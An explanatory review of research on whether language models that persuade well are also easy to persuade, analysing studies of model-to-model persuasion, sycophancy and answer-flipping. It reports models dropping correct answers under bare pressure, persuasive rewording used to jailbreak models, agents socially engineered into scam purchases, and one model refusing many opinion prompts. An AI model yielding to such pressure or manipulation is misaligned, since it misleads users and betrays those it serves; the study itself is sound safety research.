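# Do persuasive skill and susceptibility to persuasion scale together in language models?

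## How persuading and being persuaded are measured in language models

Large language models can change people's minds and other models' answers. They also change their own answers when someone argues with them, flatters them or sounds doubtful. Some experimenters now test the same models in both roles to see whether a model that persuades well is also easy to persuade, and whether that changes as models grow larger and more capable. The answer depends a good deal on what they count as persuasion.

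*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. Model B had correctly answered a multiple-choice question about which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics. The options were pigs, wild birds, bats and humans. Model A then argued for humans, on the grounds that a virus has to adapt to human hosts before it can cause a pandemic and that an outbreak becomes a pandemic only through sustained spread between people. In its written reasoning, B first noted that such viruses often start in animals, but then accepted A's argument point by point and changed its answer to "humans". A had argued about how viruses spread, although the question was about where they come from.

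How well model A persuades model B of a wrong answer does not settle how well B will persuade A when they swap roles. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in both roles. They had each model write ten-sentence arguments for wrong answers, then showed these to other models that had answered the same questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave up its right answer 99% of the time, while its own arguments persuaded the others only 24% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave up its right answer in 15.5% of cases and persuaded the others in at least 57%.

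Each model therefore gets two numbers. A model's *persuasive skill* is how far it moves its listeners on average. Its *persuadability*, which many papers call susceptibility to persuasion, is how far persuaders move it on average. In a grid with persuaders as rows and listeners as columns, skill is a row average and persuadability is a column average.

A model's measured persuasive skill and susceptibility both depend on which other models it is paired with. Nikeghbal and colleagues exclude each model's pairing with itself from its averages. GPT-5.1's skill score therefore omits one of the models that are hardest to persuade, while Llama-3.1-8B's omits the easiest. Even if all seven models argued equally well, this exclusion would put GPT-5.1's skill at about 54% and Llama-3.1-8B's at about 40%. The gap they found is wider, so some of it reflects a real difference in skill. But excluding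 self-pairings biases this kind of comparison towards showing that models that are hard to persuade are also good at persuading.

### What sycophancy, jailbreaks and social engineering each capture

Much of the evidence on persuadability comes from research under other names, such as *sycophancy*. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or defers to a user against the evidence or its own earlier answer. The usual test is to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct reply. This isolates deference to a user, but provides little evidence about how the model would respond to a real argument or a claim from a third party.

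A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use persuasion. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models refused a direct request for help with an illicit act, but often complied when researchers reworded it persuasively. Other jailbreaks rely on odd encodings or formatting and contain no argument, so a jailbreak rate reflects both how persuadable a model is and how vulnerable it is to technical tricks.

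*Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring an agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, into an action that harms the party it serves. In one task from *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), an agent shops among online listings while an advisor steers it towards a scam. The advisor's goal is to get the agent to buy, regardless of the agent's opinions. An agent can reason soundly and still fail the task because it relied on a lie.

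Results on one of these tests may not carry over to another, and models can even rank in opposite orders under two forms of pushback. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer without giving an argument. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 of its 131. When told "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 and Claude abandoned 93.

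### What "scale together" could mean

The claim that persuasive skill and persuadability scale together may refer to a *correlation across models*, in which models from many developers that persuade better also tend to be easier to persuade. It may refer to a *joint rise within one family*, in which a developer's larger models both persuade better and are easier to persuade than its smaller ones. It may also refer to a *joint change under training*, in which training that raises one in a single model also raises the other.

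A correlation across models can hold while the joint rise within families fails. Suppose two developers each release a small and a large model, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Model | Persuasive skill | Persuadability |
|---|---|---|
| Family X, small | 20 | 30 |
| Family X, large | 30 | 20 |
| Family Y, small | 60 | 70 |
| Family Y, large | 70 | 60 |

Across the four models, the correlation between persuasive skill and susceptibility to persuasion is 0.88, but within both families the larger model persuades more and is persuaded less. Something about how developer Y builds its models, rather than their size, raises both scores.

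The measured relation between size and susceptibility depends on which models are compared. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 models abandoned 64.3% of their correct answers at 4 billion parameters, 39.3% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. Llama-3.3-70B, though larger than all three, abandoned 75.8%. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found the opposite trend in the older Qwen2.5 family, where susceptibility rose with size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Hu and Qu used repeated assertions, whereas Nikeghbal and colleagues used arguments, which may explain some of the difference. In both studies, size did not predict susceptibility across families.

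Training a model further is a cleaner test of whether persuading and being persuaded share a cause than comparing different models, because the model's size and original data stay fixed. This test requires measuring both before and after training, but most training studies measure only how easily the model is persuaded.

"Scale" also has several meanings. It can mean *parameter count*, the number of adjustable values in the model. This count is ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, activates about 3 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model it outperformed. Scale can also mean *benchmark score*, as when Zhao and colleagues order their models by results on a mathematics test. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, it can mean *reasoning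 effort*. Zhao and colleagues could switch this thinking on and off in the same model, so nothing else differed. Finally, it can mean *model generation*, such as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, where size, data and training methods may all change at once and the developer seldom publishes the details. A trend in one of these senses is weak evidence for a trend in another.

### Two ways to score a change

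Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, score persuasion on a five-point scale of agreement, from 1 for complete opposition to 5 for complete support. The listener gives its view of a claim and a score. The persuader then argues for the claim, whatever its own view, and at the end the listener scores it again. Their measure, *normalised change in agreement*, divides the movement by the room there was to move. For a rise from a starting score s0 to a final score s1:

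(s1 − s0) / (5 − s0)

A listener that goes from 2 to 4 has moved two of the three points available, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. When agreement falls, the change is divided by s0 − 1, the most it could have fallen. A fall from 3 to 2 scores −1/2, and a fall from 2 to 1 scores −1. Negative scores indicate *backfire*, where the listener grows more attached to its first answer after hearing the opposite case. A model's skill is the average score across its conversations as persuader, and its persuadability is the average across its conversations as listener.

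Dividing the shift by the available room makes listeners with different starting points comparable, but it can give a smaller shift a higher score. A listener that moves from 4 to 5 scores a full 1, more than one that moves from 2 to 4, although the second has crossed from opposition to support. Averaging scores can also hide movement. A listener that scores +0.5 in half its conversations and −0.5 in the rest averages zero, the same as one that never moves.

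The other common measure is the *persuasion rate*, the share of cases in which the listener adopts the target answer. Zhao and colleagues also define a remain rate, for cases where the listener keeps its first answer, and an "other" rate, for cases where it chooses something else or gives no valid answer. Suppose a listener answers 100 questions correctly, and a persuader then argues for one particular wrong option on each. If the listener adopts that option 60 times, keeps its answer 30 times and picks a different wrong option 10 times, the persuasion rate is 60%. Nikeghbal and colleagues count any change from the right answer, so they would report 70%.

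On questions of opinion, Zhao and colleagues use three stances (support, neutral, oppose) and ask the persuader to shift the listener by one step. A listener that moves from support to neutral counts as fully persuaded. On factual questions, they always placed the right answer at option A and the persuader's target answer at option D. When they swapped the two positions, the rates changed but the pattern across models held. It is therefore safer to rank models within one study than to compare absolute percentages across studies.

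Neither measure shows what would have happened without a persuader. Hu and Qu tested this in six open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models abandoned 10.3% of their right answers when merely asked to double-check, 66.5% when six lines of text repeated a wrong answer with no named speaker or reason, and 79.4% when the text attributed that answer to a panel of expert professors. An experimenter who saw only the last figure might credit the experts with all of it, although repetition alone produced most of the effect. Estimates of persuasive skill have the same problem, since an argument that flips 70% of listeners adds little if repeating "The answer is D" six times flips nearly as many.

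Some of the measured change in a model's views is noise. Bozdag and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B five times for its view of the same claims, with no persuader present, and its most frequent score matched its recorded starting score only 16% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, the two matched 75% of the time.

### Why persuadability has a good half and a bad half

Many of these tests would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answer, even though no one could correct such a model. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) use two short dialogues to distinguish warranted from unwarranted changes. In the first, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then decides he is a poet after the user doubts it without giving a reason. This change is *unwarranted* because it comes from pressure and ends in error. In the second,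 a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects its answer to Max Bruch after reading a reference note about Bruch's concerto. This change is *warranted* because the model has a good reason for it and moves towards the truth.

Ma and colleagues test unsupported yielding on answers the model had right and evidence-based correction on those it had wrong. Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure on 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when it saw evidence. Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers but yielded on only 17.1% of its right ones. A single persuadability score would make Llama look far more open-minded, when it mainly gives up right answers more often under pressure.

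When a model readily changes its answers under challenge, the effect on its accuracy depends on how often it was right to begin with. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and is then challenged on every answer. If it corrects half of its 20 errors, it gains 10 right answers. If it also drops 10% of its original right answers, it loses 8 and ends with 82. If it drops 30%, it loses 24 and ends with 66, even though it corrects just as many errors. It breaks even when it drops 12.5% of its original right answers, because that loss of 10 cancels the gain.

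That threshold gets stricter as models become more accurate. If a model gets 95 out of 100 answers right, correcting half of its 5 errors gains 2.5 answers, so it ends up worse off if it also abandons more than about 2.6% of its right answers. A strong model therefore has to be much better than a weak one at judging when to change its answer, just to avoid losing accuracy in the conversation.

Saadat and Nemzer's results have the same structure. When asked "Are you sure?", Google's Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 errors and gave up 2 right answers, so its score rose from 169 to 174 out of 200. GPT-5.2 corrected 6 errors but gave up 72 right answers, so its score fell from 133 to 67.

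*Vigilance* is the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Robinson and colleagues test it by giving agents an advisor who is sometimes helpful and sometimes malicious. Across six recent models, malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Testing both kinds of advice matters because an agent that ignored its advisor would look vigilant if only malicious advice were tested.

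Early evidence is mixed on whether the same underlying tendency leads models both to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones when challenged. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was trained to predict whether a model would correct a wrong answer or keep it, then tested on predicting when the model would abandon a right one. When Qwen3-4B was limited to short replies, the probe scored 0.59 to 0.67, a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the model could write long replies, the probe added nothing to what the model's initial confidence already predicted. The two behaviors may therefore share an underlying tendency at the moment of challenge that longer reasoning can undo.

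### People and models as listeners

Research on persuading people defines persuasion differently. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a given direction, and includes only studies that record human responses. The questions in this research usually have no correct answer. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, asked people to rate their agreement with 56 debatable claims on a seven-point scale, before and after they read an argument.

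Experimenters studying people compare those who read an argument with a control group who did not, because a person can't consider the same question for the first time twice. Some question participants again weeks later to see how much of the change has lasted. Experimenters can erase a model's conversation and start again, so the same model can face seven persuaders on the same question with no memory of the other six. They can also fix the opening statement of the model being persuaded, as Bozdag and colleagues do, or measure the probability it gives each answer, as Hu and Qu do.

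Conversations do not alter a model's parameters, which makes models convenient listeners but also makes a change in their answers harder to interpret. A persuaded person leaves with the new opinion, whereas a model begins a new session from its old answer unless the system carries some memory forward. Even within a session, the change may not last. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested this by placing eight unrelated exchanges between the persuasion and the final question, and found that some changes of stance persisted while others faded. One Llama model had its highest rate of persisting changes when nobody had used a persuasion tactic on it.

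A high score for persuading people does not establish that a model is good at persuading other models, or the reverse. Ranking models by each skill sometimes gives the same order, as it did for three Claude models in *Persuade Me if You Can*, but that is a small sample.

### Why reported agreement may not be belief

A listener model reports its own agreement score, and it may be rating a different claim from the one being tested. In an example from Bozdag and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B ended a conversation by reporting complete support for the false claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. Its message, however, called the claim a useful teaching tool when presented "as a humorous exaggeration followed by factual information", so the model had rated a claim about teaching instead. In another conversation, the persuader, Claude 3 Haiku, gradually adopted the listener's position.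 The listener reported agreement with that position, and its score fell sharply when the final prompt restated the original claim.

Mismatches between a model's self-reported stance and its other responses are uncommon overall, but they are more frequent on false factual claims than on matters of opinion. A second model that read the listeners' closing messages agreed with their reported stance 95% of the time on opinions and 87% on false claims. When Bozdag and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B choose among written statements of its position, the choice matched its reported score on 97% of opinions but only 69% of false claims. Studies that use self-reports to measure how easily a model accepts misinformation should therefore include a second check.

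Social psychologists have long distinguished between going along with a group to gain its approval and taking its judgements as information, which can lead to private acceptance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) draws on this distinction. Researchers can look for something like private acceptance inside a model by training probes to detect whether it represents a statement as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) did this for models playing characters with outdated beliefs. Instructions and examples in the prompt changed what the models said but had little effect on those internal representations. The study tested role-play rather than argument, but a persuader also works only through the text the model reads, so persuasion could well change what a model says without much change in what it represents as true.

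One successful probe is not enough to show that a representation inside a model is a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, meaning that the representation must affect what the model does. No persuasion experiment described here applies all four.

A more practical test of persuasion is whether it changes what a model does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds on moral and safety questions, then compared what the listener said with the tools it chose in a related task. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in 43.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% and its behaviour in 37.8%. GPT-5 therefore looks nearly three times as persuadable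 as Claude when measured by statements, but only slightly more persuadable when measured by behaviour.

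## The view that persuasive models are themselves easy to persuade

A good persuader adapts to its audience by working out what the listener cares about, choosing a fitting tone and arguing from premises the listener already accepts. A language model adapts by letting the text it has read shape what it writes next. That text can include a persuader's arguments, so a model that adapts readily may also be easily persuaded. According to this *flexibility hypothesis*, more adaptable models are both more persuasive and easier to persuade. If larger models are also more adaptable, they should show more of both traits. This fits an early finding that the larger models in some older model families gave in to users more often.

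The main statement of this view is Roy's (2025) master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*. Roy tested nine models as both persuaders and targets of persuasion, and described a "persuader-persuadable duality". Roy argues that whatever in a model's architecture or fine-tuning makes it persuasive also makes it open to persuasion.

### How Roy measured a change of belief

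The nine open models ranged from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. They were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-4, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Each model played 18 invented personas, including a 52-year-old fisherman in Ghana and a 31-year-old Russian AI researcher living in Germany. The persuader model wrote a paragraph in character, arguing for or against a statement from a dataset of tweets about the war in Ukraine that human annotators had labelled for propaganda. A listener model with a different persona then read it.

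Roy measured listeners' opinions before and after the argument using the probabilities they assigned to each possible answer to five questions, rather than asking them to write their opinions down. Two questions used a five-point agreement scale, one asking about the statement being true and the other about it being false. The other three were yes/no or true/false versions of the same question. Each answer had a value between 0 and 1, and the listener's score on a question was the probability-weighted average of these values. For example, a listener that gave "agree" (0.75) a probability of 60% and "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) a probability of 40% would score 0.65.

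This produces five scores before the argument and five after it. Roy scaled each set to sum to 1, which gives two distributions, P and Q, and compared them using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. The calculation takes the midpoint M between the two distributions, measures how far each lies from it, and averages the two distances:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

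KL(A, B) = Σ A(i) × log(A(i) / B(i))

The result is zero if the argument changed nothing, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. In Roy's example of a complete change of mind, the scores go from 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The divergence between those two sets is about 0.17 with natural logarithms.

By this measure, Mistral-Nemo was the best persuader, moving its listeners by about 0.15 on average, and was also among the easiest to persuade. Phi-3-mini ranked third as a persuader and was the easiest to persuade, moving by about 0.25. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked fifth as a persuader and barely moved as a listener, at about 0.04. When these last two models were paired, DeepSeek's arguments moved Phi-3 by 0.26, while Phi-3's moved DeepSeek by only 0.04.

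### Whether the two rankings agree

The evidence for the duality comes mostly from those three models. Roy ranks all nine in both roles but does not report a correlation between the rankings. The correlation given here was calculated for this report, as were the later averages from the thesis's appendix. Roy ranks listeners from most to least resistant, so the order is reversed here to rank them by persuadability, with 1 as the easiest to persuade.

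| Model | Skill rank | Persuadability rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 5 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 36 |

The squared differences sum to 94. *Spearman's rank correlation* converts that sum to a number between −1, for opposite rankings, and 1, for identical ones. With n models, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). For the nine models here, it gives 1 − 564/720, or about 0.22. A correlation from so few models has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these rankings are weak evidence of any link.

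Two models account for 61 of the 94 points. Llama-3.1-8B is the second-best persuader and the third hardest to persuade, while Qwen1.5-7B is the worst persuader and the third easiest to persuade. Roy describes Llama as a "balanced" model that combines both strengths. But if a single trait made models both persuasive and easy to persuade, models like Llama should be rare, and a sample of nine included one.

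### What the divergence leaves out

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. A listener that moves further from an argument's position gets the same score as one that moves toward it by the same amount. The agreement score that Bozdag and colleagues use would be negative for the first listener, indicating backfire. Roy took the divergence measure from an earlier benchmark, ConvinceMe, which adds a plus or minus sign for direction, but left out the sign because the thesis was about the magnitude of belief change.

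Restoring the sign would not show whether a listener was persuaded, because Roy's persuaders could argue either side. A listener that comes to doubt a tweet was persuaded if the paragraph attacked the tweet, but moved away from the persuader's position if the paragraph defended it. Phi-3's 0.25 therefore shows that adding a paragraph to its prompt changes its answers a great deal. Some of that change may be persuasion and some may be instability, and Roy did not run a control with an irrelevant paragraph, which could have separated the two.

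Phi-3's results give some reason to suspect instability. All nine persuaders moved it by nearly the same amount, between 0.246 and 0.264. The largest shift came from Qwen1.5-1.8B, the smallest model in the study, and the smallest shift came from Llama-3.1-8B, Roy's second-best persuader. If Phi-3 were responding to the quality of the arguments, the better persuaders should have moved it more.

### Persuaders differ far less than listeners

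The same pattern holds for the other listeners. Averaged over the five non-Qwen listeners, the nine persuaders' scores range only from 0.146 to 0.157. Listeners' scores against the five non-Qwen persuaders range from about 0.04 to 0.25. The outcome in this experiment therefore depended almost entirely on which model was listening. Because the persuaders' scores are so close, their ranking can easily change, and Qwen1.5-1.8B ranks first rather than sixth on the five non-Qwen listeners.

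The Qwen models rank low in Roy's table largely because they had so little effect on one another, and those results are doubtful. In the appendix, the figures for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen persuading the 7-billion one match those for the reverse pairing to six decimal places. Several other Qwen pairs show the same duplication, which separate runs would not produce. Measuring skill only on the five non-Qwen listeners, and persuadability only with the five non-Qwen persuaders, excludes these results and lowers the rank correlation between the two from 0.22 to about 0.08.

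*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models (p = 0.596). But each group had only three to five results, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. If models really are this similar in persuasiveness, a study would need many more than nine of them to detect a relationship between persuasiveness and persuadability.

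### What happens as Qwen1.5 grows

The four Qwen1.5 models allow a comparison by parameter count within one family. Roy had expected larger models to persuade better but rejected that hypothesis, because making the persuader larger changed little and sometimes lowered its score. Persuadability did change with size, peaking at 7 billion parameters and almost vanishing at 14 billion when Qwen models argued with one another. Roy suggests that the 7-billion model understood arguments well enough to be moved by them but lacked the settled views needed to resist them.

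The collapse at 14 billion disappears when the persuaders come from other families. Those five persuaders moved the largest Qwen by 0.14 to 0.19, about as much as they moved the 7-billion one. These averages use only pairings with models from outside the family:

| Qwen1.5 size (parameters) | Persuasive skill | Persuadability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4 billion | 0.15 | 0.13 |
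| 7 billion | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 14 billion | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Persuadability rises steeply and then levels off, while skill stays flat. Hu and Qu found a similar rise with repeated assertions in the newer Qwen2.5 family. Neither version of the Qwen1.5 series shows the joint rise that the flexibility hypothesis predicts, because one of the two abilities hardly changes.

The smallest model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, may have scored low because it understood the arguments poorly rather than because it resisted them. Roy later used it to judge whether passages were biased, and it flagged almost none of them under any condition, though other judges flagged many. Roy thought it might be too small to detect subtle bias. A model that can't follow an argument would give much the same answers before and after reading it. Part of the rise in persuadability between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters could therefore reflect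 better comprehension.

### Whether flexibility explains the results

Roy's persuaders could not adapt to their listeners, because their instructions gave them their own persona and the statement but no information about who would read the paragraph. Each paragraph then went to the other five personas in the group. The experiment can show whether some models write more effective paragraphs for a general reader, but not whether a model that tailors its case to a listener is also easier to persuade.

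Roy varied how much the personas had in common, since people tend to be more open to those who resemble them. Persuasion was about 1.6% stronger between nearly identical personas than between very different ones, a difference too small to reveal much about how models use a shared background.

The experiment also required a different kind of flexibility, the ability to play a character. Roy considers Llama-3.1-8B the best at this because it wrote the Ghanaian fisherman's arguments in Ghanaian Pidgin English more than the other models did. Yet Llama was also one of the hardest models to persuade. Roy's explanation is that a model that plays a character well also keeps that character's opinions. This is plausible, but it weakens the flexibility hypothesis, because adapting closely to a role would then make a model harder to persuade.

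*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* bears more directly on whether persuasion depends on accommodating the audience. It measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then had them debate before a judge whose persona disagreed with those opinions. Each debater could choose to defend the judge's presumed view or its own. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This is evidence against the idea that the best persuaders change their position most easily, although a debater's success does not show how it would respond as a listener.

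Something other than rigidity could explain DeepSeek's resistance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues' finding that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained to reason, which may have made it more resistant without affecting how well it argues. Roy's method may also have exaggerated the effect. The method used the probabilities of the answers directly, without letting the model think first, and those probabilities may not reliably predict what a model trained to reason before answering would eventually say.

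Roy's second experiment was meant to test a related prediction, that the most persuasive model would also be the most easily led into reinforcing a user's prejudices. Mistral-Nemo responded to biased comments, sometimes with an instruction to agree with the user and sometimes with a neutral one. Other models judged whether its responses were biased. For comments about gender, they judged about 33% of responses biased under one of the neutral instructions and 43% under a bare instruction to agree. Roy took this as confirmation. The instruction to agree did make Mistral's answers more biased, but Roy tested no other model, so we can't tell whether a less persuasive one would have resisted better.

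The evidence supports this view only for particular models. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini scored high for both persuasiveness and persuadability on Roy's measure, and Google's Gemma-27b has shown the same combination elsewhere, so a developer can't assume that a persuasive model will be hard to persuade. The general claim, that persuasive models tend to be persuadable because they are flexible, hasn't yet been fairly tested. In a fair test, researchers would tell persuaders who their listeners are, fix the side each persuader argues, and record whether listeners move towards or away from that side.

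## The view that capable models persuade more and yield less

According to the *argument from capability*, language models should become more persuasive and harder to persuade as they become more capable. A more capable model has more facts to argue from and can better anticipate objections, so it should persuade more. It is also more likely to know the right answer already and to notice where an argument goes wrong, so it should yield less. Similarly, a lawyer who can write a strong brief can usually find the weak point in an opponent's, because both tasks require knowledge of the law and the ability to reason from it. On the flexibility hypothesis, by contrast, persuasive skill and persuadability rise together.

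The influenza example shows how this might work. A listener that remembered that the question was about where the viruses come from could accept most of model A's points about how they spread and still keep its original answer. A persuader that understood the question equally well could predict which change of topic a listener was likely to miss.

This argument predicts that capable models will resist only bad arguments. A capable model that has made a mistake should be easier to correct than a weak one, because it can follow the correction. On matters of opinion, where neither side has to be wrong, knowledge should protect a model less against persuasion.

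Zhao and colleagues make the main case for this view in a study first released in 2025 and later revised. They found that reasoning makes a model both more persuasive and harder to persuade, which they call *Persuasion Duality*. Roy's similarly named "persuader-persuadable duality" is nearly the opposite claim, that persuasive models are easy to persuade.

### Seven models in ten modes

The seven models were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama-3-8B, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B. Gemini, Hunyuan and Qwen3-32B can run with thinking on or off, so Zhao and colleagues included them both ways. They had the resulting ten configurations persuade one another in pairs.

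The factual questions came from MMLU, a standard four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Each listener got only questions it had already answered correctly. The persuader was told to assume that a wrong answer was true and argue for it. For opinions, the models argued over 1,000 debatable claims. This part excluded o4-mini because it refused to answer many of them.

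When the persuader used thinking, the listener saw only the finished argument in one condition, and in the other it also saw the thinking the persuader had written beforehand.

### Thinking helps listeners keep right answers

On the factual questions, listeners yielded less often with thinking on than with it off. The persuasion rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average when persuaders sent only their finished arguments, and 10.4 points lower when they sent their thinking too.

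The answer format may have enlarged the effect of thinking. The prompt told listeners to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so a listener with thinking off could not write out any reasoning before answering. When Zhao and colleagues asked models without a thinking mode to reason step by step, those models also became harder to persuade, but only slightly.

Nearly every persuader did better against weaker models, as ranked by their scores on a mathematics benchmark. Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40. It will guess about 10 correctly, so it has no reason to defend about 14% of its 70 right answers. A strong model that knows 92 answers and guesses 8 will have about 2 lucky guesses among 94 right answers, or 2%. The strong model would hold out better because it knows more, as the argument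 from capability predicts, but it need not be any better at spotting flaws.

Every successful persuasion on these questions moved a listener from a right answer to a wrong one, so the experiment can't show whether thinking makes a listener better at judging arguments or only less willing to change its answer.

### Thinking does less for the persuader

The largest effect in the study is on the persuader's side. When reasoning models sent their thinking along with their arguments, the persuasion rate on factual questions rose by about 21 points on average. But the persuader was thinking in both conditions, so this measures the effect of showing the listener more text. Meaningless padding of the same length worked nearly as well in one test. Many deployed systems hide a model's raw thinking, so they can't use this advantage.

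A better test of persuasive skill is to let the persuader think but send only its finished argument. Zhao and colleagues found that this lowered the persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan. Using a more capable persuader made little difference. The evidence that capable models resist persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that they persuade better.

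Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking can introduce conflicting content into a model's argument. A model that thinks before arguing that most pandemic viruses come from humans may recall that they often start in animals, and its argument may then convey some doubt to the listener. Knowledge should help a persuader most when good arguments exist, but these persuaders always had to defend a wrong answer. The results show how well the models persuade listeners of wrong answers, and may understate how much capability helps them persuade in general.

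### A weaker pattern on matters of opinion

Opinion claims largely remove that handicap, because either side may have a good case. Models were easier to persuade on these claims than on factual questions. In a supplementary test, Zhao and colleagues used Bozdag and colleagues' formula, where 1 means that the listener moved all the way to the persuader's position:

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B as listener | Hunyuan as listener, thinking on | Hunyuan as listener, thinking off |
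|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hunyuan, thinking on | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hunyuan, thinking off | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Thinking gave Hunyuan clear protection against only one of the four persuaders, Qwen2.5-7B. It made almost no difference against Hunyuan's own arguments and none against DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 has 685 billion parameters, but it persuaded every listener less than the 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan did.

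DeepSeek-R1 was hard to persuade directly, but on opinion claims it was easier to persuade through intermediaries. Llama-3-8B directly persuaded it on 10.9% of these claims. When two other small models passed the position along, each making its own case for it, the rate rose to 31.7%, or 22.2% with the two in the opposite order. On factual questions, the rate was 8.2% both directly and through two intermediaries.

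*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal so that the receiver revises its beliefs in the sender's favour. Both parties were language models, and stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 gained significantly more from persuasion. Planning may help more with choosing what to reveal than with writing a single argument.

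The listener's starting position also matters. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had models play users who argued with 13 AI assistants for five turns, in Brazilian Portuguese, on topics such as gun rights and free will. More capable "users" seemed to do better only when the assistant already held an opinion. If neutral listeners go along with almost any persuader, tests that rely on them will hide differences in skill. Most assistants that took a position when asked directly ended up mirroring the user in a sustained argument, so they were not especially resistant to persuasion.

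### Newer models in both roles

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so each side had a real case to make. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. When GPT-5.1 argued against the older GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The cause of the difference is unclear, as with any comparison across model generations.

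Suttle and Lillis also tested whether knowledge helps a persuader. They had two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other and gave only one a summary of the arguments from the real case, then did the same with GPT-5.1. For both models, the informed copy won more often before each of four judges, with an average win rate of about 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1. Most of these eight differences were too small to be significant individually, but all eight would favor the informed copy by chance only once in 256 tries. GPT-5.1 may have gained less because it could already think of many of the arguments itself.

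To test the same judges as listeners, Suttle and Lillis first asked them to rule on the facts alone, then showed them a GPT-5.1 argument for the other side. Some trials began a new conversation, while others continued the old one, with the model's earlier ruling still visible. The table gives the share of trials in which the ruling changed, using the higher reasoning setting for each model:

| Listener | New conversation | Earlier ruling visible |
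|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
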